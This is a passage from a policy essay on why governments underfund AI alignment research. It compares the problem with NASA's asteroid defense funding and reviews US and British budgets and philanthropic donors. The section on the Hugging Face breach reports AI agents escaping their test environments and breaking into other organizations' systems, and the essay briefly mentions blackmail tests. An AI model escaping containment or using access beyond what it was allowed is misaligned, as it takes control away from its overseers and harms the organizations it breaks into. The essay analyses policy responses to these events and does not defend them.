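If AI companies already fund enough alignment research, the next public dollar adds little, and the United States would be relying on its own companies rather than on other countries. The administration seems fairly comfortable with this. At the September 2026 launch of an executive order and an industry accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

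DARPA argues that companies will not do everything necessary, and that national security problems without an immediate commercial payoff remain "underfunded and under-explored". The argument is more convincing for particular problems than for whole research areas. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep doing substantial work on interpretability and robustness, two of AI Forge's three areas. But few companies have a commercial reason to stop an AI agent from leaking information between levels of military classification.

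Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the Action Plan's research program but asked for more work on topics that industry neglects, such as how AI systems interact. This seems the right answer to the objection, because at the spending levels discussed here, the government could leave the popular topics to companies and still have plenty of research to fund.

### Rivalry with China

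American officials may also dislike paying for research that helps China. International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) describes a new federal body, led by the Director of National Intelligence, whose job is to maintain American dominance in AI. DARPA presents reliable AI as a way to secure that dominance.

A government that treats a rival's gain as partly its own loss will fund less of a shared good. In the $40 billion example, if country A subtracted 50 cents from its own benefit for every dollar that country B gained, A would spend $6 billion instead of $10 billion. Even if it subtracted a full dollar, it would still spend $2 billion.

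The subtraction also makes little sense for the worst disasters. If a Chinese system could kill Americans, Americans benefit when its developers use a better alignment method. The American government has more reason to worry about research that makes a rival's weapons more reliable or its products more competitive, but it could pay for that research and keep the findings secret. Rivalry therefore better explains why a government would keep research secret than why it would spend little on it.

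Rivals' fear of losing a race could still reduce safety spending. Shulman and Thornley warn that competing companies and countries may cut corners, and that the *winner's curse* makes the danger worse. If several developers judge the same risk with some error, the one who most underestimates it is the most likely to go ahead. A government in a race might refuse to delay a dangerous system because it could lose the lead. It has much less reason to refuse $1 billion for research, which is small next to what it and its companies spend on capability. A race may most strongly affect officials' attention, or whether developers use the research results.

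### Whether allies would pay less

In the simplest theory, allies would cut their own budgets if the United States spent more, but they can't cut much because those budgets are already small. If the United States added $1 billion and Britain responded by closing its AI Security Institute, total spending would still rise by about $920 million. Crowding out would become a serious problem only if allies were spending billions themselves.

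The United States could also give its allies a reason to pay more by offering to match their contributions. In the $40 billion example, suppose country A commits $10 billion and promises to match every dollar others add. Each dollar from country B then buys two dollars of research, which are worth $1.60 to B at that level of funding. B would contribute $3 billion, A would match it, and the total would reach $16 billion. Both would be better off than if A had paid $10 billion alone, A by about $1.7 billion and B by about $0.8 billion.

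Such an offer works only if A still spends its first $10 billion, because B gains nothing if A uses the new money to replace its own.

How much allies spend also depends on whether they can use the American results. If American researchers publish a new method, an ally may spend less on inventing its own, but it may need more staff to apply the method and test the models its citizens use. If the research stays secret, allies have to do more of it themselves or rely on the American companies to fix their own models. The American testing center has been silent since the summer, which gives other governments a reason to keep their own institutes open, even though they will repeat some of the same tests.

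## Planetary defense as a case of one country paying

The search for asteroids that might hit Earth is a global public good that the United States provides largely by itself. It is part of *planetary defense*, which means finding such objects, working out whether they will hit, and deflecting them or evacuating people. In 2013 an asteroid only 18 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Warning of a larger one would help whichever country lay in its path, whether or not that country had paid for a telescope.

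The US Congress took an interest in the danger of asteroid impacts in the 1990s, but NASA had little money for planetary defense until the 2010s. No other country was ready to do the work instead, so the delay is a good test of whether free-riding explains low spending.

### From a small survey to a space telescope

In 1990 Congress told NASA to study how to find threatening asteroids. In 1994, the year comet fragments struck Jupiter, the House of Representatives asked for a program to find objects more than a kilometer across, which could cause a global disaster. NASA began the survey in 1998 and spent about $4 million a year on it. By the early 2010s astronomers had found roughly nine in ten of these objects.

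Smaller asteroids are harder to see and can still devastate a region. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, points out that the law provided no money for the search. For the next five years, NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff.

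NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. Astronomers had found about 24% of the objects by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The auditors concluded that the surveys never had enough money to meet the target.

Deflection progressed faster once it had a budget. In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened that orbit by about 33 minutes, from just under twelve hours. ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) calls DART the first demonstration that people can redirect an asteroid. The yearly amounts for DART in Dreier's budget table total about $314 million, though the later ones were still plans in 2019.

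To finish the search, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily from the ground. NASA gave the project less than requested in fiscal 2021. The project needed $174 million in fiscal 2023 and got $90 million. Its expected cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the planned launch moved from 2026 to no later than June 2028. The extra $600 million is about 160 times what NASA spent on the whole search in 2009.

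The telescope could launch as early as September 2027, according to David, a columnist for Space.com. NASA was still preparing the spacecraft in October 2026 (NASA 2026). The telescope needs 10 to 12 years to reach the 90% target, so NASA should reach that target, which was due in 2020, between 2037 and 2040.

### How the budget grew

The figures below are not adjusted for inflation. Those up to 2022 come from Dreier, the 2023 figure from the Inspector General, and the rest from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

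| Fiscal year | Planetary defense, $ million | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | Budget |
| 2009 | 3.7 | Budget |
| 2010 | 5.8 | Budget |
| 2011 | 7.8 | Budget |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Budget |
| 2013 | 20.5 | Budget |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Budget |
| 2015 | 40 | Budget |
| 2016 | 50 | Budget |
| 2017 | 60 | Budget |
| 2018 | 76 | Budget |
| 2019 | 157 | Budget |
| 2020 | 160 | House proposal |
| 2021 | 150 | Forecast from 2019 |
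| 2022 | 150 | Forecast from 2019 |
| 2023 | 135.5 | Budget |
| 2024 | 296.7 | Budget |
| 2026 | 304.2 | White House request |
| 2027 | 346.3 | Forecast from 2025 |
| 2028 | 81.0 | Forecast from 2025 |
| 2029 | 84.1 | Forecast from 2025 |
| 2030 | 74.0 | Forecast from 2025 |

For 2026, Congress provided $300 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). If the rest of the planetary defense program got what the White House asked for, the total was about $338 million, or roughly one dollar per American, up from about one cent in 2009. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee proposed at least $283.7 million for the telescope (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

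Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, found that the first two big increases after 2009 coincided with new plans for astronauts. The scientific case had not changed, since the danger of a large impact was already well known. When the Obama administration canceled a return to the Moon and proposed a trip to an asteroid, NASA's request for the search rose from $3.8 million to about $20 million. The request then doubled when NASA proposed to move a small asteroid near the Moon for astronauts to visit, because it first had to find a suitable one.

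The third increase paid for DART. Congress began funding the mission before NASA had formally proposed it, and Dreier suspects it did so because a Maryland laboratory would manage the mission. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to run. These explanations are inferred from timing, and a 2010 National Research Council report had also made a scientific case for more money. But NASA cited human spaceflight in its budget documents to justify both earlier increases.

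### The American share

Other countries do contribute. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes the United States as leading the effort but also names the European Space Agency, Japan and China, which is planning its own impact test. Europe launched the Hera probe in 2024 to inspect Dimorphos, and Japan supplied one of its instruments. About 30 countries have members in the International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates.

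Calculating the exact American share would require comparable budgets for the other agencies. But at $338 million a year, the United States pays more than half unless all other countries together spend at least that much, which seems unlikely. According to MeriTalk's *Trump’s 2027 Budget Request Cuts $5.6B From NASA*, NASA's administrator said in 2026 that the agency's science budget was larger than those of all other space agencies combined, though that comparison covers all space science, not just planetary defense.

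### Barrett's prediction

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful interception protects everyone. According to Anomaly, Barrett argues that a single country can have both the ability and the incentive to supply such a good. There is little doubt about the ability. The Aerospace Corporation (2018), an American research organization, wrote that it "would not be unrealistic" for the United States to handle a threat alone.

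A country's incentive to pay depends on the size of the asteroid. An asteroid more than a kilometer across could harm Americans wherever it fell. One of 140 meters would devastate a region, and the United States covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface. The United States therefore had a stronger selfish reason to look for the largest asteroids, and it looked for those first. NEO Surveyor costs $1.6 billion. Counting only lives, at the official value of $14.2 million each, the mission is worth paying for on Americans' behalf only if it saves at least 113 American lives on average. That number is much easier to reach if everyone on Earth is counted.

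But governments have done less to provide deflection, the good that Barrett's argument is about. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) used it as an example of a public good that neither markets nor governments were then supplying. The United States didn't test a method until 2022, and no country keeps a deflection spacecraft ready to launch.

Free-riding on other countries doesn't explain the delay well. Congress decided in 2005 that the search for smaller asteroids was worth completing, but then didn't pay for it. When the money came, it didn't depend on other governments agreeing to contribute. Planetary defense mainly competed for money with other NASA programs. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes it losing out to missions such as the Mars rovers, partly because many scientists valued exploration more than practical protection. NEO Surveyor was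 proposed repeatedly to a program for planetary science missions and never won. It moved forward only after planetary defense got its own budget line.

Barrett's argument was therefore a better guide to which country would pay than to when it would pay. Free-riding may well explain why other countries spend so little now that the United States is spending hundreds of millions, but it doesn't explain why the United States took so long to pay.

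### Could alignment research attract money in the same way?

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NEO Surveyor thirty times as much as it gave the AI testing center CAISI. Asteroids have several political advantages over AI, though some mattered less than one might expect.

Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact and then check it. In January 2025, the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%, and NASA's rules required it to alert the government and the United Nations. By February, further observations had reduced the chance to almost nothing. A skeptical official could have asked astronomers in another country to repeat the calculation. Researchers can measure how often an AI model misbehaves in a test, but nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe and check it in this way. Better measurement would help but wouldn't guarantee funding,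 since astronomers could already calculate orbits in the years when the asteroid search had $4 million.

The numerical target also took a long time to work. The 2005 law did not increase the budget at first, but it allowed auditors to document that NASA was missing the target. In 2020 the Inspector General recommended that NASA request enough money to meet it. NASA agreed, and in 2022 it committed to building NEO Surveyor. Congress also began requiring a report every year until NASA reaches 90%. The auditors contrast this target with NASA's aim of increasing its contributions to international cooperation, a goal with no number or date attached.

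It would be hard to write a similar law for alignment. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids exist, and that number barely changes from year to year, but nobody knows how many ways a model can fail, and each new model may fail differently. A target based on a known test might also make matters worse, since developers could train models to pass it without making them safer. Congress could instead require independent testers to examine every leading model before release. Those examinations would be easy to count, but the count would measure how much testing takes place rather than how safe the models are.

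Near misses have led to laws more reliably than to funding. The asteroid Apophis caused alarm in 2004, and a year later Congress passed the survey law without funding the survey. The search budget doubled just after the Chelyabinsk explosion, but Dreier notes that the White House had already settled its request before the explosion. AI incidents may bring in money faster, though not necessarily for alignment, as Britain's new spending on cyber defense suggests. People also disagree about what counts as a near miss. Some observers see the blackmail tests as a warning, while others consider the results artificial.

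The explanation that best fits the timing of the increases is jobs and contracts. NEO Surveyor provides work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, BAE Systems in Colorado and a laboratory in Utah, and SpaceX has a launch contract worth about $100 million. Dreier (2026) counted 53 science missions that the White House apparently wanted to end in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, but NEO Surveyor, which was close to launch by then, kept its funding.

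Funding for alignment research goes mostly to people and computing time, so fewer members of Congress have a local factory or launch site as a reason to defend it. DARPA's AI Forge program might build some support among the universities that take part. A large computing center for safety research would give a member of Congress something more visible to protect.

Relying on big projects can leave the rest of a program underfunded, however. In fiscal 2024 NEO Surveyor took 86% of the planetary defense budget. In May 2025 the office in charge of planetary defense had one full-time civil servant, and some of the older telescopes needed repairs. NASA forecasts that the budget will fall from $346 million to $81 million once NEO Surveyor is due to be in space, with no new mission to replace it. A safety computing center could have the same effect if legislators protected the building's funding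 but neglected the researchers who were supposed to use it.

Finally, no industry stood to lose money if NASA found a new asteroid threat, although planetary defense did have to compete with other science. By contrast, AI developers earn money from the systems that alignment researchers study, and a finding that a model is dangerous could delay its release. The developers may still welcome public research that makes their products more reliable, as those that helped plan AI Forge seem to, but they have more reason to resist independent tests that could block a sale.

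NASA can push an asteroid aside by itself, but a government that pays for a better training method still needs AI developers to use it. However, a government can require AI companies to fund some of the research or do it themselves.

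## Why legislatures fund AI capability before AI safety

NASA's asteroid search was underfunded for years, even though no other country was doing the work instead. AI safety may be underfunded for domestic reasons too. Capability spending benefits a few companies and districts that notice it, while the benefits of safety are spread thinly. Voters may give more credit for help after a disaster than for preventing one. Competition with China makes capability spending easy to justify, and legislators may discount a danger they can't see. Any of these could hold down safety budgets even if every government ignored what the others spent.

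### Who notices the money

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* also explains why small groups often get more from governments than large ones do. Suppose Congress can afford only one of two programs costing $300 million each. One buys computing equipment from three companies and earns each of them $20 million in profit. The other pays for alignment research worth $1 billion to Americans, or about $3 each. A company with $20 million at stake will spend $1 million on lobbyists, but hardly anybody will write to Congress over $3.

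This is still free-riding, but among the citizens of one country. An international research fund would do nothing about it.

The House's 2027 spending bill for commerce, justice and science, which covers both NIST and NSF, provides substantial funding for programs with local benefits. The House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.075 billion for 1,226 projects that individual members requested. The projects average under $900,000 each, but their total is over a hundred times CAISI's 2026 budget. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, the bill also keeps $175 million for a NIST program that helps manufacturers, which the White House wanted to end. The program has centers in every state. Neither example is specific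 to AI, but CAISI competes for money in the same bill.

### Relief and prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results of American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. They separated relief, which the government pays after a flood or hurricane, from preparedness, which reduces the damage from the next one. After allowing for lasting differences between counties, they found that the president's party gained votes from relief spending but not from preparedness spending.

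Healy and Malhotra also checked whether counties that received more preparedness money later suffered less damage. They estimated that $1 of preparedness saved about $15. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2005), by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, had estimated about $4, so the figure is uncertain. On either estimate, the government was passing up a very good investment for which voters gave it no credit.

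Alignment research probably earns even less credit. People who live behind a flood wall can see it hold back the river, but nobody can point to an AI accident that a better training method prevented. However, Healy and Malhotra studied votes for president, and members of Congress may face different incentives. Their result may also partly reflect the advantage of concentrated benefits that Olson described, since disaster relief goes to people who know they received it.

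### Competition with China

The House committee lists its AI investments under the heading of countering China. It would also raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, by 91.5%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise presents AI research as a way to make America more competitive.

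Safety advocates have adopted the same argument. In April 2026, ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked for more money for NIST and CAISI, mainly on the grounds that testing and interpretability would help the United States keep its technological edge. The signatories included safety organizations such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the software company Workday. They also mentioned protecting the public, but less prominently, presumably because they thought the argument about technological advantage was more likely to persuade the committee.

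It may work, since reliable AI is easier to sell. But it favors research that improves products, which companies already have reason to fund, over research on dangers that don't affect sales.

### Telling the explanations apart

Legislators can see a supercomputer they have funded, but they can't see a lower risk of catastrophe. If this is the main obstacle to funding AI safety, a public accident should raise safety budgets. If the main obstacle is that voters reward disaster relief more than prevention, an accident should bring money mostly for response and repair.

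| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated benefits | Safety money gains support once it pays for jobs or buildings in particular districts | Members with AI companies in their districts vote like everyone else |
| Voters reward relief more than prevention | After an accident, Congress pays for response and repair but not research | Members who funded prevention gain votes for it |
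| Competition with China | Safety projects pass when sponsors present them as a way to stay ahead | Support is the same without that argument |
| Unseen risk | Safety budgets rise after a public accident | Legislators say they are convinced, but budgets stay flat |
| Free-riding between countries | Congress cuts a program because an ally has expanded its own | A larger allied budget makes no difference |

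### CAISI in Congress

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to put CAISI into law, so open opposition on the committee doesn't explain the center's small budget. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026 but less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" for all the center's duties. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Babin apparently worried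 that a large sum would reduce support for the bill later.

Nobody in Roll Call's account of the meeting suggested leaving the work to Britain or another ally. Politicians might not admit to free-riding in public, but these two don't seem to be doing it, since the sponsor wants five times the money and the chairman agrees that the figure is too low.

Obernolte's remark fits the idea that a risk nobody can measure is hard to budget for. But uncertainty doesn't have to lead to a small budget. A month later, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science without saying how many years the money would cover.

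The bill's supporters also presented it as more than a safety measure. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists continued American leadership in AI among its purposes. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from House Science Committee Republicans, describes the center's job as evaluating risks to national and economic security, and its standards as voluntary. The committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives academics, possibly including some alignment researchers, access to computing power. ARI reported that it had received $30 million in new money for 2026, three times as much as CAISI.

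CAISI also appears in broader bills. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft, includes a section on the center and reportedly proposes $100 million a year for it. The draft would also override many state AI laws, so a member who wanted to keep those laws would have a reason to vote against the safety money. Rep. Lieu's office had published another bill with a section on CAISI in April. None of these bills would provide the money, which has to come from the spending bills.

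### The 2027 spending bills

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12, four months after the breach. Neither committee's summary gives a figure for CAISI.

| | Fiscal 2026 | House committee, 2027 | Senate committee, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
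| NSF | $8.75 billion | $7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235 million | $450 million | $414 million |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Not in summary | Not in summary |

The NIST totals are a poor guide to research funding because they include buildings and projects requested by members of Congress. AIP reported that the House would cut NIST's construction money from $386 million to $88 million. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts NIST's research budget, excluding those projects, at $725 million, about 14% less than in 2026. Under that budget, NIST could give CAISI more money only by taking it from other research.

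Congress can also protect a program's money without writing a figure into law. For 2026, it put its AI instructions in a statement accompanying the law. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice, and Science Bill*, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million of its AI money through CAISI. Because CAISI had no minimum, NIST could have given it much less and still followed the instructions.

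Neither 2027 bill had become law by early December. A temporary law funded the agencies until December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the final amounts as unsettled. In *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, House Appropriations Committee chair Cole (2026) proposed extending the temporary funding to March 19, 2027. The amendment included full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for commerce, justice and science. Under this plan, CAISI would probably continue to be funded at about its 2026 rate for nearly half the fiscal year, and the newly elected Congress would decide its funding for the rest.

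### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also left test environments and gained access to other organizations' systems. Legislators now had real examples of AI systems acting outside their developers' control.

By the end of July, soon after the attack, Republicans in Congress were moving to restore funding and staff they had earlier voted to cut from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). This roughly fits Healy and Malhotra's finding, because although cyber defense is a form of preparedness, voters had just seen the kind of attack it guards against, and it doesn't address why the agents attacked.

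Other legislators wanted rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the FRONTIER Act to include requirements on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set safety standards, make more use of AI for defense, and test whether models can escape their test environments. By December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new regulation, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

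Rules cost the government little, so a legislator can respond to the breach without finding money for research. Rules might even lead to more alignment research than a grant program would, if companies had to understand their models better to comply. A flat research budget would therefore not prove that Congress had ignored the danger.

The breach also helped bring about the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which 26 members of the House announced on November 19. Seven were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The founders named "loss of control over advanced systems" among their concerns, which is close to the subject of alignment research. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they plan to promote legislation and bring in developers and independent experts to brief members. The briefings may help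 if ignorance of the risk is the main problem. But a caucus can't spend money, and 26 members are only 6% of the House.

So far the breach has changed what legislators propose more than what they fund. The Senate's November text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), is weak evidence of how the breach affected funding, because it still has June in its heading and staff may have written parts of it before the breach. CAISI's share of the final 2027 budget will be better evidence.

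### Campaign money and the November election

Before the midterm elections, the best-funded campaign group concerned with AI was Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation. It is a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) and started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Olson's theory would predict this, since a few investors and companies had a great deal to lose from new rules.

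But the group struggled. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in mid-October that the group had received no new donations in the latest quarter and had spent only $28.4 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. The group spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores in New York, but Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and went on to co-chair the safety caucus.

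Groups that favor AI safety were raising money too. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who has long advocated AI safety laws. These individual sums don't show which side spent more overall.

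The safety groups' success doesn't fit the simplest version of the concentrated benefits argument, which implies that a cause with millions of beneficiaries will struggle to find funders. This is partly because a few rich donors and AI company employees cared enough to pay for everyone else, much as a large shipowner might build a lighthouse. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic backing a safety group while investors in its competitors paid to oppose regulation.

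Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim and Irwin write for, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the safety groups did well. These results may make members of Congress less afraid to oppose the industry, but the two sides fought mainly over regulation, and a candidate could support strict rules without promising money for research.

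Public indifference is now a weaker explanation for low AI safety budgets. More than half of those polled around the midterms considered AI a major issue, according to the caucus's press release, and 43% trusted neither party to handle it. But we can't tell from such polls whether a member of Congress would win votes by funding alignment research, which few voters could distinguish from other spending on AI.

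### Britain's security money

In Britain, only ministers can propose public spending, so Members of Parliament can't add a laboratory in their own district to the budget. The British government still plans to spend at least twice as much on AI capability as on safety, so members' local projects can't be the whole explanation. However, companies can lobby ministers as well as legislators, and ministers also want to bring jobs to particular regions.

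British ministers have found money for safety by presenting it as national security. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury justified the institute's extra £120 million in October 2026 on the same grounds. This argument is easier to make than one for preventing an unfamiliar disaster, because voters understand hackers and epidemics, and protection against them plainly benefits Britain.

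But only about a quarter of October's safety money went to AISI. The rest pays for protection against particular threats and won't change how developers train their models.

The government has not said how AISI will divide its £120 million between testing and research. Since AISI leads the Alignment Project, some of the money may go to alignment. Even a tenth of it would be about $16 million, more than CAISI's 2026 budget. Money justified on security grounds could therefore fund a useful amount of alignment research even if most of it went elsewhere.

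DARPA's AI Forge program is a clearer example from the American military, where the government wants alignment for its own use and doesn't need voters to ask for it. The government has less security reason to study failures that mostly affect ordinary users. A ministry would rather fund research on whether a model can help build a biological weapon than on why models flatter users, even though flattery affects far more people every day.

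## Philanthropic money in alignment research

Donors can pay for research on a problem before voters care about it. They fund most of the alignment research done outside AI companies, probably between half and four-fifths of it in 2025. One organization, Coefficient Giving, supplies most of the donated money.

### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2017, all donors gave only about $9 million to the field, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient.

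Coefficient Giving gave $157 million, $351 million or $409 million in 2025, depending on what we count. The $157 million, from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), covers only technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reaches $351 million by including security and field-building (training people and helping new organizations start). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reaches $409 million by adding up the public grant records of two Coefficient funds, including money for policy work.

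| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million in the main round | Mostly AI risk, including efforts to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million expected | Academic research on AI safety |
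| OpenAI Foundation | None | Over $130 million in preparation in June | Biological and cyber defense, model safety, effects on young people |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million, so SFF now partly depends on the same fortune as Coefficient. Schmidt Sciences belongs to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its safety grants by November, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to alignment.

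Manifund, a small grantmaker, also gives estimates for nine other funders. The estimates for all thirteen add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%.

To compare this with government money, suppose that Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety and Schmidt's $10 million were all that donors spent on alignment research in 2025. This total omits smaller donors but includes some technical work that isn't alignment. Philanthropy's share then depends on which government spending we count.

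| Government spending counted as alignment research | Amount | Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Alignment Project only | $36 million | 82% |
| All of AISI and CAISI, and a tenth of NSF's AI research | $164 million | 50% |

The Alignment Project figure overstates government spending because it includes private money and covers several years, but both rows leave out research agencies outside Britain and the United States. Donors' share has probably risen since. If technical research makes up the same part of Coefficient's giving in 2026 as it did in 2025, that share would be about three-quarters even by the less favorable method.

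### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit. That is slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical AI safety research in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, leads Resolution. Of the grant, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

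Resolution wants stronger grounds for confidence in alignment than good test results can give. Its researchers plan to use AI systems to help develop mathematical theory about alignment, and to check the theory with small and medium-sized experiments. They would also consider evidence of why alignment is hard a success. Resolution is betting that current models are good enough at theoretical work to speed it up greatly. If they aren't, much of the money will have gone into an approach that academics could have pursued more cheaply.

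No government has made an alignment grant of this size. When the Alignment Project launched, it offered up to £1 million per grant, plus computing credits, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Its entire fund has since grown to just over £27 million, or about $36 million. The firm part of Resolution's grant alone is three times that amount. DARPA and NSF expect to pay about $1.5 million for each project in the second round of AI Forge.

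Those government grants each fund a single project, while Resolution's grant funds a whole organization, so AISI is a fairer comparison. At AISI's planned budget of about $80 million a year, the full $160 million would last two years. Resolution hasn't said how many years its grant should last.

### Weiss-Blatt's map

Critics of the AI safety movement have made their own estimates of its funding. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He cited a finding by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology and culture, that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025).

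In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a funding map with a total of nearly $3 billion. The total doesn't measure actual spending, because it combines grants already made, transfers between organizations and projections of future giving. Grantees often make grants of their own. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, and BlueDot has since given out about $9 million. Adding the two amounts could count the same dollars twice. Projections can also be wrong. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but then recommended more than $56 million.

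Weiss-Blatt is right that the sums are large and come from few people. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, which is consistent with a figure of $3 billion. But much of Weiss-Blatt's interest is in campaigns for regulation, so the map is a poor guide to how much donors spend on alignment research.

### Do donors replace governments or draw them in?

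In the earlier two-country example, a donor's gift of 30 raised total research by only 10, because both governments cut back. Donors could also increase government funding, an effect called *crowding in*, if they build a field that governments then find worth funding.

Most research on government funding and private giving examines whether the first displaces the second. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*, combined the results of many earlier studies. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In studies of real charities, it raised them by 6 cents. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, found that donations to American charities fell by about 75 cents per dollar of government grants, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising after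 receiving a grant. Few donors seem to have stopped giving because of the government funding itself.

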